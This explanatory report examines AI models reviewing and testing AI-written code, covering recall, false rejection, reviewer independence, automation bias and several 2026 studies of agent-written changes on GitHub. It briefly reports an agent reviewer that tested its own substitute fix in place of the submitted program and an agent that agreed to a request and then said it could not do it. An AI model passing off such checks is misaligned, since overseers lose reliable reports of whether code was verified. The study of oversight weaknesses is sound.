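# Automated review and testing as oversight of AI-written software

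## What checks does software pass through, and which of them does AI now perform?

Most software development consists of small edits to existing programs. Programmers call a proposed edit a pull request on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and a diff at Meta. Both are called changes here. A change goes through a series of checks on its way into the codebase (the program's files) and then to customers. For decades, people did the checks that needed judgement, and simple programs did the rest.

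Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now both write and check software. Many work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, found that about 23% of developers still write most of their code by hand, and that even in this group agents generate around a tenth of the code. The same kind of model also reviews changes, writes tests and investigates failures. The same system, or two of the same kind, may therefore write and check a change, which raises the question of whether the check is still effective.

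### From request to live shop

An online shop makes a convenient example. Its marketing manager wants a new discount: 10% off orders of £50 or more.

A marketing manager's one-line request for an offer with a £50 minimum spend is too vague to build from. It leaves open whether the £50 includes delivery and whether a customer can also use a voucher. Before AI, a product manager or analyst would ask the marketing manager such questions and write the answers into a specification, a statement of what the code should do, which may be a formal document or a few lines in a ticket. This step is meant to prevent a program that correctly implements the wrong rule, such as one that counts delivery towards the £50 when only the goods should count. Later checks can miss this error because they mostly compare the code with the specification. In 2026 a language model can expand the manager's request into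 a page of requirements, with the open questions listed at the end. It can also fill the gaps with guesses without marking them as guesses.

Next, somebody decides where in the software to put the rule. If it is only in the checkout page, the phone app will charge a different price and refunds will be wrong. A senior engineer used to catch such mistakes by reviewing the design. Coding agents now often draft a plan before they edit anything, and an engineer may or may not read it. There is little research on these early stages. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026), which describes a course where student teams built business software with coding agents, repeats several researchers' complaint that far more research covers coding and testing than requirements, design or deployment.

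The code comes next, and this is where AI is used most. Programmers have always had some mechanical help here, such as compilers that reject code with broken grammar, but now the agent writes the rule itself. If it compares £50 with an order total that includes delivery, a customer with £46 of goods and a £5 delivery charge gets a discount the shop never intended to give. This is a fault, which means code that does not do what the people who asked for it meant. The code still compiles and runs, and it looks fine to anyone who has not read the specification.

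Code review is the first real chance to catch the mistake. Another programmer reads the change before it joins the codebase, and comments on it, approves it or sends it back. Reviewers look for faults the author missed, security holes, and code too tangled for anyone else to maintain. A colleague who knew about the delivery question would probably stop at the words "order total". An AI reviewer is a language model that does the same job. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers. ADMIN Magazine's *Sonar Survey Shows How Developers Rank AI’s Effectiveness* (2026) reports that 55% use AI for code review, and that AI's effectiveness score is 47% for that task, compared with 74% for documentation.

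Tests check for the fault by running the code. A unit test gives one small piece of a program a known input and compares the output with an expected value. For example, £60 of goods should produce a £6 discount. A regression test is one that the team keeps from earlier work and reruns with every change, to check that existing features, such as the staff voucher or the refund calculation, still work.

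The oracle is whatever decides that an output is right. In the discount test it is the figure of £6, and the reliability of that figure depends on where it came from. A tester who works it out from the specification can check the code against it, but one who runs the new code and copies down the result has a test that the code will pass, right or wrong. Neither test finds the fault, because £60 of goods earns the discount with or without delivery. Somebody has to think of testing a £46 basket to find it.

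Before AI, developers and specialist testers wrote these tests. In Sonar's survey, 75% of respondents now use AI to generate them. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026) suggests more limited use in testing. The median developer used AI for five kinds of coding activity but only two kinds of testing activity, and 43% of respondents rated the tools' effectiveness at finding bugs as high or very high. The two results are compatible if many developers use AI to write some tests but fewer use it for other testing work.

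For every new version of the change, a server builds the program and runs all the tests, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Bowley's *More code, less delivery* describes the CI pipeline as the automated process that teams use to build, test and move code towards production. If a test fails, the team's settings usually block the merge, the step that adds the change to the shared codebase. CI is meant to catch broken builds and clashes with code that colleagues wrote in the meantime.

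Conventional software ran builds and tests long before language models existed, and it gave the same result every time. JetBrains' *AI in DevOps* (2026) attributes the slow adoption of AI at this stage to teams wanting consistent, reproducible signals just before a release, whereas a language model can give different results for the same code. In JetBrains' 2026 survey of CI practice, reported in Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), 48.8% of organisations use AI for at least one task connected with the pipeline, but only 8% run AI steps directly inside a build or test. This suggests that models mostly write tests or explain why they failed, while conventional software still runs them. Some organisations do use AI for quality or security checks that can block a build.

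After the merge the change goes live. Careful companies use a staged release, for example to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, to limit the damage from anything the earlier checks missed. Meanwhile, monitoring programs record error rates, response times and sales, and alert an engineer when a number leaves its usual range. If something is wrong, the engineer can roll back, which puts the previous version back into service, and the team can then revert the change, which removes it from the codebase. Programmers call a failure in software that people are using, such as an outage or a loss of data, a production incident. The discount fault might never become one, because it produces no error message and its only sign is a slightly lower profit margin on small orders, which somebody would have to think to monitor.

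People still do most of the work of deploying and running software. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 67% of developers who use AI use it to generate code in familiar areas, 61% to debug, and 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The exact percentages deserve little weight because respondents are volunteers whom the site recruits mainly through its own channels, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. But the makeup of the sample is less likely to explain such a large gap between writing and running software.

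The late stages feel the effects of AI all the same. At Spotify, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes merged each month, and the company then reworked its testing, its monitoring and its capacity for rollback. That is a sensible order of worry. If twice as many changes arrive and the earlier checks miss the same fraction of faults, twice as many faults reach customers. (DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in 2025 that AI raises output, often at the cost of stability, as Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises it.)

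### Recall and false rejection

A check can miss a faulty change or flag a correct one, and a single "accuracy" figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Recall is the share of faulty changes that the check flags, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct changes that it flags. A reviewer who rejects everything has perfect recall but is useless, because they also reject every correct change.

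Because most changes are correct, even a small false rejection rate produces many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes, 50 are faulty. A reviewer with 60% recall flags 30 of those and misses 20. If its false rejection rate is 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 correct changes, so about three in four of the 125 flags that programmers must check are false alarms. Programmers then start to skim the flags and let some of the 30 real faults through. A team therefore can't judge an AI reviewer from a study that reports only its recall.

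### When a check counts as oversight

A software change goes through many steps before it reaches customers, and only some of them are oversight. A model that summarizes the change, for example, does not check it. A check counts as oversight of the author when it meets four conditions.

The check has to be able to stop the change. A failed test that blocks the merge can do this, and so can a reviewer whose approval the team requires. An AI reviewer cannot if the author can close its comments without reading them. An engineer who can roll back the change can also stop it, but only after some customers have paid the wrong price.

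A reviewer also needs a standard to compare the change with. Some standards apply to any program, so a reviewer can object to a crash or a leaked password with only the code to go on. But the rule that delivery should not count towards the £50 is specific to this shop, and even a clever reviewer can't know it without the specification.

AI puts the most strain on the condition that a reviewer be independent of the author. Of the 20 faulty changes that the first reviewer missed, a second reviewer with the same 60% recall would catch 12 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's. If it had exactly the same blind spots, it would miss all 20, and each faulty change would have two approvals. Human colleagues aren't fully independent either, since they share training and habits and sometimes the same misunderstanding from a meeting. Independence is a matter of degree, and the degree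 between two models, or two sessions of one model, has to be measured.

Last, someone has to be accountable for the check. A colleague who approves the discount will have to explain herself if the shop loses money, which gives her a reason to read closely. Automated checks can meet this requirement if a person is responsible for the decision to rely on them. Teams have used tests to block changes for decades, and the engineers who chose those tests are accountable for relying on them. The same could be true of an AI reviewer, provided that someone actually takes responsibility for the decision to trust it.

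Human review does not always meet these conditions either. For example, a tired colleague with the power to stop a change may instead approve its 900 lines in two minutes.

### Advice and replacement

At any of these stages, AI can advise a person, who reads its comments and then decides, or it can replace the person, so that its verdict takes effect without anyone reviewing it. The distinction depends on what happens by default, and job titles and product names are a poor guide to it. A manager who approves whatever the AI reviewer has passed is nominally taking advice, but in practice the AI has replaced the manager.

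Replacement also has a mild and a strong form, depending on whether the AI reviewer can approve changes. If it can only block them, it adds a check to the existing ones, and the worst it can do is waste people's time with false rejections. If it can approve them, it removes a check, and every fault it misses goes on to the next stage, so recall (the share of faults it catches) matters much more.

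Most organisations say they still keep AI in an advisory role. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Use of AI agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% a year earlier, yet 63% rarely or never let agents run fully autonomously, and 60% block them from making unapproved system changes. In Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), a survey of 500 engineering leaders by a vendor of release tools, 57% said their teams keep a human involved in reviewing every line of AI-generated code. These leaders were describing their own organisations, so the figure is probably a better guide to policy than to what teams do when they are busy.

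In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the roughly 14,300 people who answered the question about trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. *What Should I Do?* (2026) drew on valid responses from 860 developers to produce guidelines that each pair a use of AI with something developers demand of it in that use. Such conditional trust makes sense while a person does the verifying. But when a model also writes the tests and reviews the change, developers who say they can easily verify the output may be relying only on another model's approval.

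Companies are under pressure to replace human review because AI generates code faster than people can read it. Teams that use AI told JetBrains that the volume of generated changes delays their reviews, and 29% of the engineering leaders Harness surveyed reported more time spent on code review than before. These companies can merge fewer changes, hire more reviewers, or let software approve some changes, as Meta has done.

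## Who reviews the code that AI agents write, and what comes of the review?

GitHub publicly records who wrote each change to the open-source projects on its site, what comments it received and whether it was accepted. Many coding agents propose changes from their own accounts or sign the change descriptions. Researchers can therefore identify a large share of agent-written changes and see who commented on them.

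### Reviews on the public record

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these changes, 61% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. A person visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the changes.

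The 61% may reflect people accepting agents' work with little scrutiny, but it could also reflect projects that ignore everyone's changes, not just agents'. Duma and colleagues therefore also looked at repositories where both agents and people had proposed changes.

| Same repositories | Agent-written (9,616 changes) | Human-written (5,574 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
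| A person took part | 30% | 31% |
| Of reviewed changes: AI reviewers only | 58% | 53% |
| Of reviewed changes: people only | 8% | 25% |
| Of reviewed changes: both | 34% | 22% |

In these repositories, agent-written changes were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones. The high overall share of unreviewed agent-written changes comes from the other repositories, where about 74% had no recorded review. Some of those repositories are probably one-person projects, where the owner ran the agent and nobody else was around to comment. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

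Human-written changes are also a low standard for comparison, since a third of them had no recorded review. Review used to be more formal. In 1976 Fagan introduced inspections with assigned roles, a meeting and a round of rework, and reported that in some cases they found up to 80% of errors before testing, as Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. Most projects have since replaced the meeting with written comments that reviewers add when they have time, which is quicker but much easier to skip.

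"No recorded review" also covers cases where someone read a change carefully and merged it without commenting. Such silent approvals can be very common. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the internal records of a mid-sized business software company. By April 2026, people there reviewed 68% of changes but commented on only 21%, so counting comments would have missed about two-thirds of the human reviews. Open-source projects have different habits, so the same correction doesn't carry over directly, but the share of agent-written changes that no one looked at is surely below 61%.

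In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues call this agent steering and distinguish it from evaluation, in which the reviewer judges the code. A reviewer who tells an agent to rerun the tests may not have opened any files. But steering can also follow careful evaluation, as when a reviewer of the online shop's discount finds that delivery is wrongly counted toward the £50 total and tells the agent to leave it out.

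So the steering figure is a poor measure of lost scrutiny. The remaining comments aren't a good measure of scrutiny either, because they include "LGTM" (looks good to me) and "thanks". The researchers could not consistently separate such remarks from real evaluation, so they put both in one category.

### AI reviewers on agents' changes

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public activity across GitHub from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and identified 2.83 million agent-written changes. They detected an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of changes with a detected AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

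The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 changes, and a different product reviewed 45,269 (4,773 changes had both kinds of review). In most of the same-product cases, GitHub's Copilot reviewed its own changes. Other products reviewed nearly all the changes by Anthropic's Claude Code that had a detected AI review. The split probably depends more on which products come with a built-in reviewer than on anyone's judgement about whether the reviewer should be independent.

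The same-product figure can't serve as a count of same-model review, in which the model that wrote the code also checks it, because one product may run several models and rival products may run the same one. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those of other agents, so comment counts don't suggest that it reviews its own changes more leniently. However, a minority of heavily commented changes accounts for much of that gap, and Copilot's changes may also differ from those of other agents.

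Some of the other 91% of agent-written changes may also have had an AI review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recognised AI reviewers by signatures, such as a vendor's account name or a standard line of text in a comment, so they would miss a tool they had not catalogued or one whose vendor had removed its signature. They would also miss a review that a developer asked a model to do on her own computer before she proposed the change, because it leaves no trace on GitHub.

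The count of 248,641 is therefore a minimum. The 8.8% is harder to interpret, because the method also misses many agent-written changes, and nobody knows how many of those had an AI review. In the more popular repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took part in reviewing about 35% of agent-written changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed some of the same changes.

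### What becomes of AI reviewers' comments

An AI review improves the code only if someone acts on it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. On GitHub, a reviewer can suggest replacement code in a comment, and the author can add it to the change directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit moved the code closer to it and that edit remained in the merged version. Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

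AI reviewers made about 88,000 suggestions and human reviewers about 26,000. Their adoption rates imply that developers used roughly 14,500 suggestions from each group. Developers did not use the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions but may still have had to read them.

Incorrect suggestions account for only part of the five in six AI suggestions that developers did not adopt. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted suggestions that had drawn a reply. Of these, 29% were incorrect or would have broken the code. In 24%, the developer fixed the problem in another way, so the comment had probably been useful, and in 16% the suggestion was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the issue. Most AI comments get no reply, and developers may ignore those for different reasons.

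More than 99% of the AI reviews in this dataset were of human-written code. In the 928 conversations where an AI reviewed agent-written code, a related edit followed the opening comments 31% of the time. The figure was 25% when an AI reviewed human-written code and 48% when a person reviewed it.

Review conversations were about 12% longer when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed other people's. Some of the extra discussion was wasted. In one exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits into a separate change, and the agent agreed but later said it had no way to create one.

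Adopted AI suggestions also made the code slightly longer and more complex. On average, each added 0.24 lines to its file, compared with 0.09 for a human suggestion. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths a program can take, rose by 0.04 with an AI suggestion and fell by 0.06 with a human one. These increases aren't necessarily bad, since a fix that handles an empty shopping basket, for example, adds both a line and a path. Over thousands of suggestions, though, they could make a codebase harder to maintain.

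Developers inside companies may take AI comments more seriously. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 changes in which developers acted on many of the automated comments. They also reported faulty and irrelevant comments, and changes took longer to close.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared how often projects merged agent-written changes that reviewers had commented on but not formally approved or rejected. Projects merged 45% of the 281 changes with only AI comments and 68% of the 1,176 with only human comments. To explain the difference, the researchers examined the 98 changes with only AI comments that projects had closed without merging. They searched the comments for keywords that signal something important, such as a crash, a security hole or a performance problem. In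 60% of these changes, no more than 30% of the comments were useful by this measure.

The paper concludes that noisy AI feedback contributes to abandonment, but its evidence doesn't establish this. It did not score the comments on merged changes, which may have been just as noisy. Its keywords would miss a comment like "this total includes delivery", which the shop's programmer needs to hear. And 36 of the 98 closed changes had comments from GitHub's security-scanning account, a narrower tool than a general AI reviewer.

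A simpler explanation for the difference in merge rates is that people comment on changes they care about. A change that no maintainer wants gets only automated comments until somebody closes it. Some of these projects may even have been right to drop the change because the AI reviewer had found a real fault.

### Overload and automation bias

A person may approve a change without checking it much, and the most obvious reason is workload. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's workload had roughly doubled.

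The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra work by approving about twice as many changes without comment.

Reviewers there did not review agents' work less closely than other changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that those the company had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

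Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Developers reported more and larger code changes, fatigue, and reviews that became shallow or did not happen. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. This shift could be a good use of people's time if something else reliably catches low-level faults.

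Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try the tools, so this doesn't show that the tools are useless. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on practitioners' discussions, describes a more gradual problem in which reviewers who skim learn less about the codebase and so become worse at reviewing it later.

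A reviewer with plenty of time may still check too little because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves. People with this bias accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the system did not mention. Diomidis Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), adds that language models write code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. He also points out that a programmer who misunderstands a program will usually fail to change it, whereas a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that she only thinks she understands.

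Few experiments have tested how starting from an AI's review affects human code reviewers, and the most direct one is already old. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults and poor coding choices in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. The developers did some reviews unaided and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers' final reviews contained a median of 50%, with or without ChatGPT's help.

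The aided developers mostly commented on the places that ChatGPT had already flagged, so they largely missed the same problems it did. If they had searched the code as well as the unaided developers, they should have found about half of what ChatGPT missed and reached roughly 70%. They did not save time either. Even developers given a complete list of the planted problems, presented as an AI review, were no faster than those who worked alone, apparently because they had to read and check each comment.

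The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and current models find more problems than GPT-4 did. A better AI review gives human reviewers a better starting point but also more reason not to look for other problems. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code before consulting the AI's comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias in the review of AI-written changes among the questions that need controlled and field studies.

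People don't necessarily review code less carefully when they believe AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants. Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it carried the label, by about 60% for one of the more complex passages. Their eye movements, which get shorter when people read line by line, stayed the same length, so they spent more time without reading in finer detail. The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found. The participants also had no backlog and knew that a camera was tracking their eyes.

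Reviewers' habits may change with repetition, which an hour-long laboratory study can't capture. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on GitHub over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

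Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers stop looking hard after many acceptable changes. They take the drop in comments as a sign of this. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers acknowledge that they have no separate measure of the code's quality, so they cannot tell whether reviewers grew careless or had good reason to trust the code.

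### Whether the reviews catch faults

The GitHub studies cannot show whether a review caught the faults in a change, because GitHub has no record of faults that nobody noticed. A change without comments may have been correct, or the reviewer may have missed its faults. An AI comment that the author dismissed may have been right, in which case the fault is still in the program. To calculate recall, the share of faults that a review catches, researchers need a set of changes whose faults they already know.

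Data from after the merge is somewhat more informative. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes while AI took over much of the reviewing. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to remove the change instead of patching it. The shop's delivery fault could go unnoticed for months, leading to neither a revert nor a bug fix in that time.

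## How many faults does an AI reviewer catch, and how often does it reject correct code?

Two experiments from November 2026 tested AI reviewers on code with known faults. In one, the reviewers caught about 99% of the faulty programs. In the other, they caught 10.7% in a single reading. Both used short functions, many of them solutions to the same two sets of Python exercises, so the difficulty of the exercises can't explain much of the gap. Most of it probably comes from differences in how the faults got into the code.

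### Faults that researchers planted

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated an experiment in which Jin and Chen had found that language models reject a large share of correct code. The experiment used pairs of short programs. One program in each pair should satisfy a written requirement, and the other has a planted fault. Six models from six vendors read one program at a time, along with its requirement, and decided whether the program met it.

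One of the faulty programs is meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself repeatedly, but it passes the arguments in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 5.5 tried it on 35 and 21, found that it would get stuck repeating the same step, and proposed a fix that gave the right answer, 7.

When the prompt asked only for a verdict, the six models accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When it also asked for an explanation and a fix, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%. The longer prompt led to more false rejections but gives the programmer an explanation and a fix to check. When the models correctly rejected a program, other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault, and 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests.

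The models differed much more in false rejection than in recall. Before Farrag's final corrections to the benchmark, the verdict-only false-rejection rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Farrag also cites a study by Mahmud in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, while all but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A team choosing between models for tasks like these should therefore mainly compare their false-rejection rates.

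Letting a reviewer run code did not obviously help. In a side experiment, a coding agent from OpenAI caught all 157 faulty programs it reviewed but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In nearly every session where it ran code, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it did not test whether the original program was wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

The figure of 3.7% comes from a long correction of the benchmark. With Jin and Chen's scoring and the programs as they released them, Farrag's models would have rejected 14.9% of the "correct" programs on a verdict-only prompt. (Jin and Chen's own models rejected 41.9%. The models and the settings both changed between the studies, so nobody can say how much of that improvement is due to better models.)

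Much of the trouble came from a set of exercises called Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Its released tests defined a list of checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 entries labelled faulty. The set's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different exercises. Eight programs labelled correct failed stronger tests, and they appeared 46 times in total, so a reviewer who rightly rejected one of them could be marked wrong about six times.

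Farrag first reran the programs against the strongest public tests, removed duplicates and dropped programs whose labels disagreed with the results. On this audited set, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs. Further checks, which included trying counterexamples on programs that a reviewer had rejected, then found faults in 79 "correct" programs that had passed the audit. For example, one exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference solution returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A reviewer would be right to reject that program, but the benchmark would count this as a false rejection.

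With those programs removed and a few others restored, the rate fell to 3.7%. That is probably slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden faults mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected, and the accepted programs that the benchmark counts as correct may contain similar faults. Some of the 79 programs also fail only at extreme values, such as integers too large for the computer to store. A team that considers such objections pedantic would count rejections of these programs as false, which raises the rates for the two prompts to 5.0% and 8.7%.

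### Faults that had already passed the tests

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used faults that a model had made while trying to write correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,080 solutions to short exercises and could see some of the tests for each exercise. Dong discarded 60 solutions that failed these tests and ran the rest against a larger hidden set. The 110 that failed became the faulty programs, and 150 sampled from the 910 that passed became the correct ones.

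The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from a different vendor. It saw the specification, the visible tests and the program, and graded each finding as advisory or serious enough to block the program. Only blocking findings counted as flags. In one reading, it flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs and about 4.5% of the correct ones. The second percentage is calculated from Dong's other figures.

Dong then repeated the review and measured union recall, the share of faulty programs flagged in at least one reading. After eight readings it was 30.0%. If every faulty program had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged at each reading, eight readings would have caught about 60%, so the reviewer was often flagging the same programs again. The eighth reading still flagged some new ones, adding 1.9 percentage points.

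False flags accumulate in the same way, because one mistaken reading out of eight is enough to flag a correct program. After eight readings, the reviewer had flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling twenty readings from three models raised recall to 48.2% and the false-flag rate to 36.0%.

Giving the reviewer an extra instruction had a larger effect than having it read the code more times. When Dong told the reviewer to find what the visible tests do not cover, the share of faults caught in at least one of eight readings doubled to 60.9%, but the false-flag rate more than doubled, to 36.7%. In a smaller trial, the model that wrote the code revised it once after the review. The instruction again produced many more flags, but the share of programs passing the hidden tests rose by only 5.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

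The wording of the task also mattered on scientific code. When Dong described a whole research problem but submitted the code for only one step, the reviewer flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because the step did not solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task cut this to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs the reviewer caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. A team that splits a feature into several changes could get the same useless objection if the reviewer sees only the description of the full feature.

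Dong also replaced the reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same vendor as the one that wrote the programs. Over eight readings, it flagged only 4 of the 110 faulty programs, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra. This doesn't show that Claude is more lenient toward code written by Claude, because Sonnet blocked fewer programs of every kind, including only 3.3% of the correct ones, and graded many of its findings as advisory. If any finding counts as a flag, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

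The two reviewers also ran with different settings. Sonnet ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so repeated readings could add little. The difference in recall was 10 points after one reading and 26 after repeated readings, so this comparison can't show whether a different model makes a more independent reviewer.

### Why the results are so far apart

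Farrag and Dong used different models, prompts and rules for what counts as a rejection, and any of these could contribute to the difference in their results. But Dong also planted faults in some correct programs and gave them to the same reviewer. Over eight readings, it flagged 90 of the 92 programs with planted faults, compared with 33 of the 110 with natural ones. The two groups came from different exercises, so some of the natural faults may have been in harder programs. Even so, the gap is so large that the most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is whether the faults were planted or natural.

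A planted fault is typically a small edit to a program that otherwise works, and the rest of the program shows what the edited line should do. Dong's natural faults come from a model's attempts at fully correct code, which had passed all the tests available to the model. Many of them involve cases where the specification didn't define the correct behavior, so the reviewer had little to compare the code with.

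The studies also differ in how many false flags were real faults. Many of the rejections that were first counted as mistakes in Farrag's benchmark turned out to be right. Dong took 20 correct programs that the reviewer had flagged and ran them on the inputs mentioned in its findings. Only two gave a different answer from the reference solution. So a team can't assume that most false flags are real faults its tests have missed.

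A third experiment used more realistic code and got results in between. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, took 90 changes that coding agents had written to resolve real bug reports in Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Stronger tests, then a check of the labels, classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole codebase and run their own tests.

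The share of faults caught ranged from 22% for Haiku at low effort to 55% for Opus at high effort. The models rejected between 6% and 20% of correct changes. All three caught more faults at high effort than at low. This is to be expected, since Opus at low effort approved 18 changes without any reasoning, and six of them were wrong. When Opus reviewed 20 changes a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on every one. Dong's reviewer was less consistent, so repeated reading would probably add less with Opus.

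Opus also seemed to have memorized many of the official fixes. Given only the bug report, it reproduced about two-thirds of the fixes' changed lines that were not in the report. In reviews where its memory of the fix was decisive, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder bugs may explain some of this difference, but it is still a reason to be cautious about applying results from famous open-source projects to a company's private code, which the model was not trained on.

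The labels are a weak point here too. For 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, a model classified the bug report as not requiring the behaviour that the failing test checked. Shen and colleagues may therefore have counted some reasonable approvals as missed faults.

### A hundred changes, ten of them faulty

How useful a reviewer's flags are to a programmer depends on how many of them are right. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, which is close to the 10.8% that Dong found (110 of the 1,020 solutions that passed the visible tests). With eight readings, the reviewer flags 3 of the 10 faulty changes (30.0%) and 14.4 of the 90 correct ones (16.0%). So only 3 of its 17.4 flags, or 17%, are right. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other results.

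| Faults and reviewer | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, verdict only | 9.9 | 3.3 | 75% | 0.1 |
| Planted faults, with explanation and fix | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% | 0.1 |
| Django changes, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | 5.5 | 5.1 | 51% | 4.5 |
| Faults that passed the visible tests, one reading | 1.1 | 4.1 | 21% | 8.9 |
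| The same faults, eight readings | 3.0 | 14.4 | 17% | 7.0 |
| The same faults, eight readings with the added instruction | 6.1 | 33.0 | 16% | 3.9 |

If a reviewer flagged changes at random, 10% of its flags would be right, so Dong's reviewer does somewhat better than chance. But it only slightly reduces the share of accepted changes that are faulty, from 10% without review to about 9.4% with one reading and 8.5% with eight.

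A smaller share of a reviewer's flags are right when faults are rarer, so programmers will find the same reviewer more annoying as their code improves. If only 2 changes in 100 are faulty, the verdict-only reviewer tested on planted faults would raise about 2 true flags and 3.6 false ones, so only 35% would be right.

Averaging the rows of this table would be misleading, because recall depends on which faults reach the reviewer, and that depends on what earlier checks removed. If Dong had kept the 60 solutions that failed the visible tests, and the reviewer had caught all of them, the reviewer's recall from a single reading would have been 42% instead of 10.7%, without any change in the reviewer. The higher figure would exaggerate what the review adds, because the tests would have caught those 60 solutions anyway.

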